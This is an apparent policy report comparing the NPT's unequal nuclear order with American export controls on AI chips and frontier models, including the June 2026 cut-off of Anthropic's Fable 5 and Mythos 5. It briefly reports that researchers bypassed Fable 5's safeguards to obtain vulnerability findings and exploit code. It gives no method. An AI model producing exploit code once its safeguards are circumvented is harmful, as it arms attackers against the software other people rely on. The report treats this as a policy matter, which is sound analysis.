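Matching can only account for differences that researchers can observe, which excludes a secret wish for the bomb. If members wanted nuclear weapons less to begin with, in ways the variables miss, the study would credit the treaty with restraint that would have happened anyway. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Governments also conceal when programmes begin and end, and so few states have built a bomb that recoding two or three cases can change a finding. CSIS considers the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question, because nobody can assign treaty membership at random.

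If the estimate is roughly right, it would be good evidence that a two-tier regime can restrain the states in its lower tier. It would not show that the inequality is harmless, because the comparison is between states inside an unequal treaty and states outside it, and no equal treaty on nuclear weapons existed at the time. A fairer NPT might have done better, or it might never have existed because the nuclear powers would not have joined.

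### Fear of sanctions

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that the threat of sanctions deters the states they would hurt most from ever starting a nuclear programme. Governments that depend heavily on the United States for trade or protection, and believe the threat, do not start one. Only isolated regimes with little to lose proceed, and sanctions then fail against them. Miller therefore considers it misleading to judge sanctions by the states that have suffered them, such as North Korea and Iran, neither of which gave up its programme under sanctions.

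Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University. His doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), attributes most of that decline to the threat of American sanctions. Miller dates the change to the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat credible. He tested the argument on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, on a new data set of American sanctions against nuclear programmes, and on the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. The thesis adds that the threat can also stop a programme already under way if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions, as Taiwan did.

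The decline may have had other causes, since membership of the NPT roughly doubled between 1970 and 1975 and exporters tightened their controls after India's test. Miller's comparison between states partly answers this objection, because the decline was concentrated among countries that depended on the United States, whereas export controls applied much more widely.

Miller's measure of dependence makes it hard to isolate the effect of legitimacy. He writes that dependent states have more to lose from sanctions and are also "more likely to be sensitive to US-sponsored norms." A South Korean government that gave up its programme may have feared for its alliance, come to share the American view of proliferation, or both, and the statistics would look the same in each case. His evidence therefore supports the coercive explanation best, but it does not exclude some effect from belief.

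The threat also works only if a state believes that complying will spare it punishment. Miller (2019) urged Western governments to give prompt and meaningful relief to states that accept a nuclear bargain, tell companies clearly what business they may then do, and sometimes put the nuclear issue ahead of other disputes.

### Protection by allies

American and Soviet protection gave many capable states a reason not to build nuclear weapons. In Asterisk, Robichaud describes the arrangement as transactional. Washington offered security to allies in Europe and Asia that gave up nuclear ambitions, while Moscow suppressed such ambitions within the Warsaw Pact. West Germany and Japan are the clearest examples, since both could have built weapons and had frightening neighbours. Adam Scheinman (2021) lists American guarantees among the main causes of restraint identified in the literature, along with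 cooperation between the major powers and wide support for a non-proliferation norm.

In Hurd's terms, a security guarantee works mostly through self-interest, although a threat to withdraw it is coercion. The guarantee makes exclusion easier to accept, because the protected state gets some of the protection a bomb would have given it, but it doesn't make the treaty fairer. If this is why Germany complies, its compliance depends much more on confidence in the United States than on any view about Article VI.

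A survey of foreign-policy elites in sixteen European NATO countries tested that dependence. Support for acquiring nuclear weapons rose modestly when the United States threatened to abandon allies that did not spend more on defence. Unconditional signals of weaker commitment, such as withdrawing American forces, raised it further. The survey measured support for a policy, which falls far short of a weapons programme, but no comparable survey of elites seems to have tested how unfairness in the NPT would affect that support.

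Security guarantees also complicate the demand for disarmament, since American cuts might frighten allies into building their own bombs. Jeffrey Knopf, who led a research project on such guarantees, found that allies judge them more by the quality of the relationship, the extent of defence cooperation and the chance to be consulted than by the size of the American arsenal. On that evidence, the United States could reduce its nuclear forces without losing its allies' trust, provided it consulted them first.

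### A bargain backed by force

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman include both voluntary restraint and coercion in a game-theoretic model, which describes mathematically how each side chooses when its best move depends on what the others do. The model combines two older views of the NPT, as a grand bargain between the two classes of states and as a cartel of the powerful.

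In the model, most states prefer a world where few states have the bomb to one where many do, so they abstain willingly if they expect others to abstain. A few want the bomb regardless. The superpowers force those few to comply, and they act together because neither wants to bear the burden alone or let the other take advantage. Enforcement assures the willing states that their neighbours won't cheat, and it stays manageable because most states are willing.

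Suppose, for example, that the two superpowers can restrain four determined states at once. With three such states, the regime holds. If fear or resentment makes three more states determined, the superpowers can no longer stop all six. States that had abstained only because their neighbours did then have a reason to start their own programmes. A small fall in willingness to comply could therefore do a lot of damage near this limit, even though earlier falls of the same size had no visible effect.

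This gives the worry about unfairness a plausible mechanism, though Coe and Vaynman's model does not include unfairness. Their willing states abstain out of self-interest, because they prefer the result. To support Nakamitsu's warning with the model, one would have to show that resentment changes governments' preferences enough to outweigh the safety they gain from their neighbours' restraint.

Several scholars assessed the model in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). Julia Macdonald found it convincing but noted that it assumes two superpowers in charge. She asked what would happen if the United States became unwilling to enforce the rules, or if China did not share its interest in enforcing them. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputed the account of why the superpowers began to collude. Coe and Vaynman stress the trouble that France and China caused their patrons after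 getting the bomb, whereas Nuti thinks that Moscow always worried most about Germany, and that both superpowers wanted to stabilise the Cold War once each could destroy the other. His objection leaves the logic of enforcement largely intact.

Macdonald's question has become more pressing. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, warns that rivalry between the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation the regime rests on. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the regime will then have less unwilling compliance and will need more willing compliance than before.

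None of this is direct evidence that unfairness leads NPT members to build weapons, and the list of known offenders suggests that it rarely does. Iraq, Libya and Syria ran illicit programmes, and Romania and North Korea secretly extracted plutonium. Mexico, Ireland, New Zealand and South Africa, which have complained about disarmament for decades, have done neither since joining. India is the best case for a link, but it never joined the NPT and had other motives for testing, so nobody can say how much the inequality contributed.

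### North Korea's withdrawal

Only one state, North Korea, has withdrawn from the treaty, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* It joined in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and the IAEA asked to see two more sites. North Korea responded in March 1993 by giving notice of withdrawal under Article X, citing American military exercises with South Korea and bias by the agency. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice one day before the three-month notice period ended.

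A 1994 agreement froze North Korea's plutonium programme but collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused the country of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea revived its earlier notice of withdrawal from the treaty and declared that it would take effect the next day, since all but one day of the required notice period had already passed. The other parties have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006.

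North Korea's charge of bias was a complaint about unequal treatment, but it came after inspectors had found a discrepancy, so it looks more like an excuse than a motive. Hurd thinks excuses still deserve attention, because a government that justifies itself in a treaty's own terms may be admitting that the treaty has some authority. The simpler explanation here is that North Korea already had something to hide and Article X offered it a legal way out. No other member followed, though one might have expected some to if many had been staying in reluctantly.

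### Iran's choice

Iran, a member of the treaty since 1970, is the case to watch now. It has hedged for decades by building enrichment plants that it defends as its right under Article IV. Robichaud writes that Iran was caught running a secret weapons programme and might already have succeeded if it had been more patient. In a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%, not far below the roughly 90% used in weapons.

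In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Within days Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States soon joined in. A second round of attacks followed in 2026. At that year's review conference, as Flatoff and Kimball report, Iran and some other states stressed that two nuclear-armed states had attacked the safeguarded facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Many others wanted the conference to express concern about Iran's own breach.

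Both complaints have some substance, since Iran had failed to meet its obligations and the treaty gives no state the right to bomb another for that. The attacks also added a new kind of inequality. A nuclear-weapon state under the treaty and a state that built its weapons outside the treaty attacked a member whose sites were open to inspection. A government that expects the same treatment may well ask what protection it gets for admitting inspectors.

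Some Iranian politicians have drawn that conclusion. In September 2026 a group of them submitted a bill to leave the NPT (*Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster, 2026). *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Beloved John, 2026) reports that many argued staying in would "bring nothing but losses". Nine days later the deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said that parliament would consider the proposal (*Iranian official*, Israel National News, 2026). Withdrawal was still only a proposal by mid-November, though a senior lawmaker called it a "serious national demand" (*NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, Press TV, 2026).

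Other Iranian politicians oppose leaving the treaty. The Egyptian newspaper Veto (2026) quotes Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the parliamentary committee on national security, who said that Iran would stay in on the instructions of more senior officials. In his view, Iran should withdraw only once it has a nuclear weapon, and even debating withdrawal in parliament could harm Iran further.

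Bakhshayesh Ardestani was weighing disadvantages, and so were the bill's supporters when they spoke of losses. Neither argument rests on a belief that Iran ought to obey the treaty, or on the five nuclear-weapon states' failure to disarm. This resembles what Hurd expects of a state that complies from self-interest under threat, which constantly recalculates and remains a member only while membership serves its interests. The attacks may have pushed Iran towards leaving the treaty, but fear of more attacks also seems to be one reason it stays.

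One withdrawal and one unfinished debate are weak evidence about why states leave. Both countries were in dispute with the inspectors and faced a serious military threat, so nobody can separate resentment of unequal rules from fear as a motive. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years?* warns that the treaty's shrinking legitimacy could lead some states to doubt whether non-proliferation is best for their security. That may be right, but so far no state outside the Middle East and North Korea has come close to acting on such doubts.

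### Refusing stricter rules

If unfairness affects compliance, the effect is most likely to appear in whether states accept the regime's extra, voluntary duties. A government that builds a bomb risks sanctions and war, and one that leaves the treaty alarms its neighbours, but one that declines a voluntary agreement risks little. On Hurd's account, legitimacy should also matter most for these duties, because coercion is badly suited to tasks that need willing cooperation. Inspectors, for example, find secret work much more easily when the host government helps them.

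Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, gives the most careful treatment of whether signs of commitment to disarmament by the nuclear-weapon states lead other states to support non-proliferation. He argues that the link could be direct or indirect. If it is direct, the conduct of the nuclear-weapon states drives another state to seek the bomb. If it is indirect, their broken promises make other states less willing to help enforce the rules, which makes it easier for the few that do want a bomb to get one.

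Knopf compared the arguments on each side but did not measure either effect. He grouped the arguments under security, bargaining within the regime, norms, domestic politics and psychology, and found that none held everywhere. For example, sceptics are often right that states arm against regional rivals regardless of what the five nuclear-weapon states do, but India's rival was China, one of the five. Knopf concludes that some link probably exists, that its strength varies from case to case, and that the benefit of more disarmament would probably be modest.

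Fairness is the strongest reason he finds to expect a link. The five nuclear-weapon states ask others to accept the Additional Protocol and limits on making nuclear fuel, but they have not kept their own side of the original bargain. His summary for policymakers, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, cites research showing that people react strongly to unfair treatment. Some states might therefore withhold cooperation even though they would be worse off if others got the bomb.

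The best-known experiment of this kind is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Many people still refuse low offers. Officials who decide on nuclear inspections, however, are risking their country's security rather than a few pounds of their own, and they have colleagues who can argue them out of refusing. The experiment makes Knopf's mechanism believable, but it provides little evidence of how often governments behave that way.

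New Paradigms Forum's *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?*, by a former American official, counters that proliferation problems grew worse over two decades in which the superpowers' arsenals were "plummeting". Knopf answers that excluded states look for signs that the five intend to give up their weapons eventually, such as American ratification of the test-ban treaty, rather than counting warheads. This is consistent with what those states say, but it makes the claim that disarmament wins cooperation harder to disprove, because whenever a cut brings no extra cooperation, the claim's defenders can say it was the wrong sort of cut.

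American policymakers have still taken the indirect link seriously. Kingston Reif (2013) recounts that in 2009 a bipartisan congressional commission doubted that American reductions would influence North Korea or Iran. But it warned that other nations might not support non-proliferation efforts if the nuclear powers took no further agreed steps to rely less on their weapons. The Carnegie Endowment drew a similar distinction in 2000, when it said that most countries would not build bombs out of frustration at American hypocrisy.

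The Additional Protocol offers some evidence, but it is easy to misread. Many of the several dozen states that have not brought the protocol into force have hardly any nuclear material and little reason to hurry. Iran has used the protocol to bargain. It applied the stricter inspections voluntarily from 2003, stopped in 2006 when the IAEA referred its case to the Security Council, resumed under the 2015 nuclear agreement, and stopped again in 2021 after the United States had left that agreement.

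Brazil is the closest fit to the claim that states obey unequal rules less. Its 2008 National Defence Strategy rules out any addition to the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states make progress on disarmament. Brazil also has other motives, since it wants to protect its centrifuge design and is developing a submarine reactor. Egypt ties its refusal to accept further restrictions to Israel's position outside the treaty, which is a complaint more about a neighbour than about the five nuclear-weapon states.

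Both countries belong, with Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, to the New Agenda Coalition, which campaigns for disarmament. After the 2026 conference, the six jointly complained that the nuclear-weapon states had shown too little flexibility. Yet the other four have all accepted the Additional Protocol. Six governments with much the same view of the treaty's unfairness have made different choices about inspections, and the two that refused the protocol each had its own further reason.

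## The AI capability hierarchy that already exists

An AI capability hierarchy is a lasting ranking of states by what AI they may build, what AI they may use, or how much say they have over the rules. Something close to one has formed without a treaty. Every non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT agreed to join that treaty, but nobody asked states to agree to their places in AI. Differences in money and talent explain much of the ranking, but export controls, mostly American, have added legal tiers, and one government can write, change or drop those controls by itself.

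### Building, using and setting the rules

A state ranks high on building if developers on its territory can train frontier models. It ranks high on use if its people, companies and agencies can lawfully get the best models, wherever they were made. It ranks high on rule-setting if it can decide what other states may build or use, through its own laws or a vote in a joint body.

The simplest ranking is by ability to build AI models. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that American companies make the most powerful models, and that the United States and China have a large share of the world's top AI researchers, computing power and investment. In early 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that about three-quarters of the AI supercomputing capacity in its catalogue was in the United States and 15% was in China. No third country came close, though the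 catalogue covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers and companies have built a great deal more since.

The other two rankings do not simply follow from the first.

- China comes second in building, but US law limits the chips it may buy, and the leading American developers do not offer their models there.
- Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands has a frontier developer, but each could hold up everyone else's.
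- The United Arab Emirates is building very large data centres and filling them with chips that need an American export licence.
- India has no frontier developer and no say over American rules, yet some of its organisations were reportedly among the first outside the United States to get one of the most capable American models.
- Britain and France belong to the privileged class of the NPT. For most of the second half of June 2026, an American order put their citizens on the forbidden side of a line in AI, along with nearly everyone else in the world.

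Vashistha (2026) complains in the Time magazine article *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that countries other than the United States and China have little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. The complaint is fair for most countries but somewhat too strong for the few that control part of the supply chain.

### Chip controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It defined the chips by technical measures, such as how many calculations they perform and how fast they exchange data. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so US law can bind most of the world's supply. Japan and the Netherlands added their own limits on chipmaking equipment in 2023, under American pressure.

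Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with versions for China that fell just below the limits. In October 2023 the department changed its criteria to cover these chips, and began requiring licenses for exports to about forty other countries through which chips might reach China. In December 2024 it extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips need.

Since then the controls on China have loosened, with interruptions. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. The conditions included testing in the United States and a limit on quantities, and the presumption of refusal remained for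 newer chips. Unlike the NPT's cut-off date, which has not changed since 1968, the threshold for chip controls has changed almost every year.

### The Diffusion rule

The closest thing to a written class system was the AI Diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department issued on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It sorted the world into three groups.

| Group | Members | Advanced chips |
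|---|---|---|
| Close partners | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and ten EU members | No national limit |
| Middle group | About 120 countries, including India, Brazil, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | A national cap of roughly 50,000 chips through 2027, with exceptions |
| Arms-embargoed countries | About two dozen, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Sales effectively forbidden |

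The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful models, unless the developer had published them.

Countries in the middle group had ways to get more. Small orders did not count towards the cap, a government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls, and individual companies could earn larger allowances by meeting security standards. The rule therefore offered a kind of exchange, although the United States alone set the terms. It offered no such route to a country that simply thought the list was wrong. The rule put seventeen EU members in a lower group than the other ten, although all of them belong to the same single market.

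Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* records that the Trump administration announced two days earlier that it was withdrawing the rule because it had "stifled American innovation". The department also said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. American negotiators drafting the NPT in the 1960s had worried about the same resentment.

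The Harvard essay treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, the United States still treated countries unequally. The older licensing requirements remained, and Washington negotiated large sales one at a time. In November 2025, it authorised one company in the Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. The ranking became harder to see, and a country's place in it depended more on what its leaders could agree with the White House.

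### The cut-off of June 2026

Controls on chips mainly affect who can build AI models. In June 2026 the United States used the same body of law to control who could use a finished model.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had already created a small hierarchy. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners but not to the public, because the model was unusually good at finding software flaws. Under a programme named Project Glasswing, the partners were to find and repair flaws before attackers found them. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and health care (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* names 14 of these countries, citing the Financial Times: eight in Europe, plus Australia,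 Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. All are on friendly terms with the United States. The EU's cybersecurity agency was also about to get the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

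At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued that day. It did not apply to older models. Anthropic could not immediately check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy that Bloomberg obtained.

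The explanation for the order came later. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order denied American allies something they could have got from a Chinese model.

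The government lifted the licence requirement in stages. On 26 June a second letter dropped it for supplying Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Anthropic described these as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Foreigners who worked for them or for Anthropic could use the model again, but allied governments were still waiting. On 30 June a third letter ended the requirement for both models (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)), and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government on when Glasswing partners abroad would get Mythos 5 back.

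OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6, faced a less formal restriction. On 26 June the company released it only to a few "trusted partners" whose identities it had shared with the government. Winter-Levy writes that the government barred a public release, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the government's action as a request. Fortune (2026) also contrasts this request with Anthropic's case, and mentions an executive order from earlier in June under which companies could voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, such a request was probably hard to refuse. OpenAI complied but objected to making the arrangement a long-term default, partly because it kept the best tools from "global partners who need them". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the government cleared a broad release on 7 July, and OpenAI set the launch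 for 9 July.

### Whether using a model is an export

The order to Anthropic rested on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for seeing such a risk, but finds no precedent for using it to require licences for foreigners of every country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

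It is also doubtful that anything left the country. Someone who uses Fable 5 from Paris sends it a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department concluded that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The government's best argument is that users can gradually copy some of the model's capability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The Harvard essay finds this argument weak because the regulations do not treat merely potential access to a technology as a release of it.

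Objections came quickly from inside the United States. Members of the House of Representatives questioned the new use of export powers on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026), and five days later a customer with employees in Canada sued. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Foreign governments had no comparable way to object. An NPT member can at least block a review conference's final document, but the Canadian government had no vote in any process that could have changed this order.

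### "Trusted partners" at the G7

G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, with both models still switched off. Some delegates talked with the Americans, chiefly Lutnick, about letting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, regain access to the leading American models despite the ban (Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026)). Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* presents the idea as a compromise. The French government thought that withholding such models from allies was itself dangerous, because allies needed them to protect energy, water and health networks.

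Few of the leaders seem to have objected to tiers as such. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the gathering it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models, and she praised American efforts to make companies act responsibly (iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, went further and said the technology's potential "should be available for all countries" (The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026), a goal that a scheme for a limited number of partners would not meet.

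It matters a great deal whether the partners are countries or companies. If Washington trusts a country, that country's government can decide which of its hospitals and banks most need the model, but if Washington approves companies one by one, it makes that choice for other countries. The exemption of 26 June listed individual organisations.

At a closed lunch on the last day, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind addressed the third ranking by proposing a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, but nothing binding came of it (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the leaders ask finance ministers and cybersecurity experts to study frontier models but do not mention access to them. They do urge all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions",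 in a passage about energy and other commodities.

### How other states have responded

Some governments want their own models and data centres. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said on his way to the summit that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" and that the cut-off showed the need to "build out and diversify". *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) also describes a Canadian plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies. The European Commission has proposed laws to favour European cloud, AI and chip companies, and wants to build very large computing centres, which it calls gigafactories. Both initiatives predate the cut-off of 12 June, though it gave their supporters a vivid example.

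A national model reduces a country's dependence on foreign developers, but it usually runs on chips subject to American export law. Winter-Levy therefore puts more weight on leverage. If a country supplies something the American AI industry cannot easily replace, the US government will hesitate before cutting that country off, and this leverage is useful however the technology develops. Few countries have it, and many have taken no serious steps of any kind.

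Open-weight models are a cheaper way for a state to secure its access to AI, since no government can switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded. The most capable of these models are now mostly Chinese. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads there in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. In late 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its model for South-East Asian languages built on Alibaba's Qwen. These choices are weak evidence of a reaction against American controls, because Chinese models are also cheap, good and easy to adapt. With these models, though, a state can rank fairly high in AI use without Washington's permission, as long as it can accept less than the best.

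China has built its diplomacy on this. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. On the day the G7 summit ended, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China was speeding up the organisation's creation and invited every country to join. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this invitation, and the accompanying offer of cheap or free models, with the G7's talk of access for a chosen few. The offer resembles the promise of technology in Article IV of the NPT, except that the recipients need not renounce anything. But it is no more binding than the American arrangements. Nothing obliges a Chinese developer to publish its next model, and an organisation open to all may still leave most decisions to its founder.

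### Restriction without a bargain

American export controls on AI work more like a suppliers' cartel, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, than like the NPT. The United States restricts what other states can get and promises them nothing in return. It has accepted no duty to share civilian benefits, to limit its own models or to explain itself at a conference every five years. The NPT's nuclear-weapon states did make promises, which they have kept poorly but which other governments often cite.

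In some ways the AI controls are even more one-sided. The suppliers' group acts only by consensus and publishes its guidelines, so a customer can find out what it must do to qualify. The June order came from one department of one government, named no conditions that a foreign user could meet, and took effect the same evening. But it ended after 18 days, and no amendment procedure or veto could block its removal, whereas the NPT's cutoff date has kept India from counting as a nuclear-weapon state for more than half a century.

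The lack of a bargain also leaves the other side without obligations. Germany has promised not to build a nuclear weapon, but it would break no promise by training a frontier model, buying Chinese chips or joining a Chinese organisation. A cartel must also worry about suppliers outside it, and the largest outside supplier in AI is giving its product away.

Still, the security case for restricting some models is strong. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The first Glasswing partners used its predecessor to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and an attacker with the same tool might have found any of them first. In June the company expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards, so even a short head start for defenders was valuable. A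 treaty would have taken years to negotiate. Chip controls have a similar justification, since they slow an adversary's military use of AI and officials can count chips at the border. A government also doesn't usually owe its rivals compensation for declining to arm them.

This case supports keeping a dangerous tool from most people, regardless of nationality, much more than it supports a line between Americans and foreigners. Project Glasswing chose partners by how much damage an attack on their software would do, and required them to meet security standards. Those criteria let in a Korean or Italian organisation with vital systems to protect and kept out most Americans. The June order excluded those defenders along with other foreigners, but lawful permanent residents of the United States did not count as foreign under the regulations, whatever their nationality.

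## Whether a dividing line in AI would be permanent

A rule that divides states can outlast the gap in ability behind it. India has had the bomb for decades and has closed much of the gap with the five recognised powers, but the NPT still classes it as a non-nuclear-weapon state. A gap can also last with no rule behind it, as with the machines that print the most advanced chips. No treaty forbids other countries to build them, but only ASML in the Netherlands can.

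A dividing line in AI could be permanent in law or in capability. Governments might write a division into law that remains after the excluded states have caught up, or those states might never catch up, regardless of the law.

### What would keep a rule in place

A law lasts as long as the states that could repeal it want to keep it. The drafters of an AI agreement could easily copy the NPT's amendment veto, but they would have more trouble copying its definition of a nuclear-weapon state. The NPT defines one as a state that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That test never needs updating, because a device that counted in 1967 still counts. Drafters could mark the boundary for AI in at least three ways, and some would stay usable longer than others.

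- A list of named states, or a date, could stay in force for ever. It would not track ability, so a state on the forbidden side might overtake one on the other side.
- A fixed technical level goes out of date. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, so more and more models cross the mark, and some researchers already want to raise it tenfold.
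- A rank, such as a ban on building anything at the frontier, moves with the technology and keeps its meaning. But somebody has to decide, over and over, where the frontier is.

The EU's threshold applies to every developer and forbids nothing, so it does not create a class of excluded states. But it does show how quickly a numerical threshold becomes outdated.

### A gap that needs no rule

RAND, an American research institute, has modelled competition between blocs of countries on three dimensions: how advanced their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have built up. Under some conditions the blocs converge. Under others, the leader's AI speeds up its own research, or the leader reinvests what it gains from using AI, and the gap widens, even with no law dividing the blocs, until falling behind becomes "essentially permanent".

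There is some evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, unusual access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a commentary on that assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its central finding is that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice their rate of March 2024 to October 2025, within a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the increase. The estimate covers only one company, and outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A gap between states would compound in this way only if the leader's AI sped up research more than its rivals' AI did, and Chinese developers can use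 AI for research too.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, expects the compounding to occur between countries as well. In an interview with Reed, he argued that once economies depend on frontier models, the countries that have their own will keep widening their lead, and the others will be left as customers. He thinks a group of allied democracies could build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. If his estimate is right, the gap would be permanent only for countries that can't raise that much money, alone or with partners.

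### Three objections to the nuclear comparison

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, doubt that any line in AI could hold as the nuclear one has. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they object that AI is general-purpose, that its inputs are hard to withhold, and that its strategic value is continuous. They are arguing against an IAEA for AI, but each objection is also relevant to how long a division would last, and the three do not all support the same conclusion.

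Only one use of nuclear technology, weapons, matters greatly to world politics. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and a country can prosper without it. AI has uses throughout the economy, so every excluded state has commercial as well as military reasons to cross a dividing line, which makes the line harder to maintain. If the line does last, the excluded states lose much more economically than they would under a nuclear one.

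The NPT could compensate states that gave up the weapon by offering them civilian nuclear technology. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) explain that this worked because a country can run a power reactor on imported fuel without enriching uranium, and that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements of this general kind with nearly 50 partners. They find no such separation between civilian and weapons uses in AI, because a system that helps chemists design a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. This slightly overstates the case, since Anthropic tried to create that separation by putting stronger safeguards on Fable 5 than on Mythos 5. But Amazon's researchers got past those safeguards, so the method is not yet reliable enough to base a treaty on.

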